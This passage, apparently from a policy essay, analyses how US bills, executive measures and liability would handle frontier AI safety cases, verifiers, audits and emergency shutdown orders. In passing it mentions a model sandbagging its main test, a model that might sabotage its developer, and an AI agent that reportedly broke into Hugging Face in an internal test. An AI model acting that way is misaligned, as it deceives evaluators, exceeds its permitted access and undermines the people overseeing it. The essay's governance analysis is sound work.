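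The rules for verifiers are stronger than the terms METR has negotiated with Anthropic. A verifier would have a legal right to unredacted records and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't persuade it to soften the report before the government saw it. It would also have to disclose any material limits on its access.

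A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer did not make. This gives the verifier a good reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to protect itself by listing every imaginable deficiency, which would make the report less useful to decision-makers.

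The bill would let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if they described and justified what they had removed. Its rules on audit reports are confusing. One part has developers send the government a redacted copy, but another requires them to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress should keep the second rule, since an official who sees only the redacted copy can't judge whether the redactions are justified.

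### What happens to a bad document under the bill

A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million a day.

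A bad safety case would not be enough on its own for the Secretary to issue an emergency order, because missing evidence doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent. If a developer gave no evidence that its model wasn't sandbagging in its main test, the verifier could report the gap and recommend further tests, and the Commerce Department's regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

The bill reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, because the Secretary would have to let a model keep running until there was evidence of imminent danger. For frontier AI, that evidence may be least available when the Secretary most needs it, because the developer holds the best test results and logs.

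Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, outlined changes on 19 November that would address much of this. Broadband Breakfast reports that the changes would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. They would also let stronger state laws survive, while the July version would bar states from imposing their own new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has not yet released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's other main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

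### Other American proposals

A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November comes closer to requiring consent. Their American AI Security Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. The review would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model that seemed likely to sabotage its own developer might still pass.

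The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might therefore not have covered it.

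Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies be required to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. Government facilities would also test high-risk systems before release, which could stop a dangerous model. But ten years between renewals is far too long for the charter to be much evidence about current risks.

For now, the federal government relies on companies' cooperation. A June executive order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days, and explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment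 but no penalty.

This table compares what the laws and proposals would do with a safety document.

| Law or proposal | Who writes it? | Who reads it? | Who must judge whether it is adequate? | Can a poor one stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU impact assessment | The project's developer | The authority and the public | The authority | Yes, the authority can refuse consent |
| British nuclear licensing | The operator | Mainly the regulator | The operator and the regulator | Yes, the regulator can withhold permission |
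| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI developer | The AI Office, with some public summaries | Nobody before release, though the AI Office can investigate | Only if the Commission intervenes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large AI developers | The public and state officials | Nobody | Not by itself |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Depends on what the developer and state disclose | The auditor judges compliance only | Not by itself |
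| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, its auditor and, for the largest companies, a verifier | Officials, with redacted versions of some documents for the public | The verifier | Not without a finding of imminent risk |
| American AI Security Act | The developer supplies information | The NSA | The NSA judges the model's capabilities | Generally yes, unless the NSA is late |
| White House Accord | The company and its auditor | The company decides | The auditor, without legal powers | No |

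### Which review criteria need an authority

A reviewer doesn't need legal power to find an invalid argument, an imprecise claim, a saturated test or a summary that leaves out the main limitation. Expertise and access matter much more here.

Someone needs the authority to enforce a review's conclusions. A reviewer can fail a document on a gate item, but that stops nothing unless the company has agreed to stop. Expiry dates and conditions such as human review also need enforcement. If the safety case for M, the invented coding model, expires on 31 March and engineers are still using M in April, someone needs the power to make them stop.

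The section on alternatives is also much weaker for AI. A planning authority can refuse a quarry because a better site exists, but a company that has already spent heavily on training a model may list "don't release it" as an alternative without seriously considering it.

The hardest question is who accepts the residual risk. A competent authority, which has legal powers and some accountability to voters, can accept a risk on the public's behalf. Neither a company nor its external reviewers can do that.

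### What partly replaces an authority

Published reviews can damage a company's reputation, which gives it a reason to fix a poor report. This pressure is strongest if the company has promised in advance to publish the reviews, because people will then notice if one is missing. But customers may not understand a long technical review, and a company that expects to be first with a valuable model might tolerate some embarrassment.

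Unlike an outside reviewer, a board can refuse to approve a launch, so it should receive critical reviews directly, without waiting for executives to summarise them. But directors share responsibility for the company's success, and a board that rejected a launch would have to explain the lost revenue to investors. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's oversight trust are useful to the extent that their members can say no without losing their positions.

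Auditors can make a company's statements more reliable, and a legal duty to hire one keeps the company from dropping the audit when money is short. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessments, though it didn't endorse the whole bill. Such support makes a law easier to pass. It may also mean that the companies don't expect the audits to restrict them much.

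Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules as well as government power to halt dangerous models, Lau and colleagues report. Liability doesn't require a regulator to understand every model in advance, and a careless safety case could become damaging evidence in court. (It could also make employees reluctant to write down their doubts.)

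The main limit of liability is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release brings $20 billion in benefits, all of it to the company, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The highest tolerable probability of catastrophe is 20 billion divided by 10 trillion, or 0.2%. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose only a tenth of the damage, so the release is worthwhile to it up to a probability of 2%. Insurance could narrow this gap only if an insurer could cover such a loss. And if a catastrophe killed the people who might have sued, or destroyed the courts, liability would achieve nothing.

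### Should approval be a legal condition?

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which campaigns to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless government steps in. Developers' conflict of interest is a good reason to agree with him. A legal condition would also apply to a developer's competitors, so waiting would put the developer at less of a disadvantage.

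Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This argument is convincing for weapons, since intelligence agencies know things about foreign weapons programmes that nonprofits cannot look up. It is less convincing for misalignment, where the most relevant expertise is inside AI companies and a few research organisations.

The main objection to statutory review is that nobody knows how to write a full safety case for frontier AI. An authority that demanded a full case would have to refuse every model, and accepting much less might give the public false confidence. Companies could also become less careful once they had an official approval to point to. The British nuclear rule that the operator remains responsible is a sensible answer to that carelessness, but it doesn't resolve how to write a full safety case.

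Another objection is delay. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act praised it for protecting the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Delay can also reduce safety if a new model would have helped defenders find security flaws.

A rough calculation shows why people can disagree about requiring approval. Suppose 5% of proposed releases would cause harm valued at *D*, an authority would stop half of those, and each review involves delay and staff time valued at *c*. Approval then prevents an average harm of 0.05 × 0.5 × *D* per release, so it is worthwhile if *D* is more than 40 times *c*. A catastrophe would easily meet that threshold. But if the authority would stop only one dangerous release in a hundred, *D* has to be more than 2,000 times *c*. Both thresholds would be higher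 if the calculation included safe models that the authority wrongly refuses. Someone who expects severe harm and a competent authority should therefore favour approval, but there is a reasonable case against it for anyone who doubts either.

The authority's independence also matters. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department great power over AI companies. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, the department's agents spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Whatever the explanation, any approval law would need a conflict-of-interest rule like the EU Directive's, and probably a body more independent of politicians and chip companies.

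A modest form of approval seems worth trying before a full one. An authority could refuse a release if the developer had failed to state a precise claim, test the system it planned to deploy, or estimate the residual risk. A small staff could check these things without claiming to know that the model was safe. The benefit might be limited because developers would quickly learn to meet the requirements. But DeepMind's safety case suggests that even a leading company can miss some of them.

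Any such law also has to specify what happens if the authority runs out of time. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency with too few staff would end up approving models it had never examined. If the harm could be irreversible, it would be safer to let the authority extend the deadline, as long as it publishes its reasons, and to let the developer challenge the delay in court.
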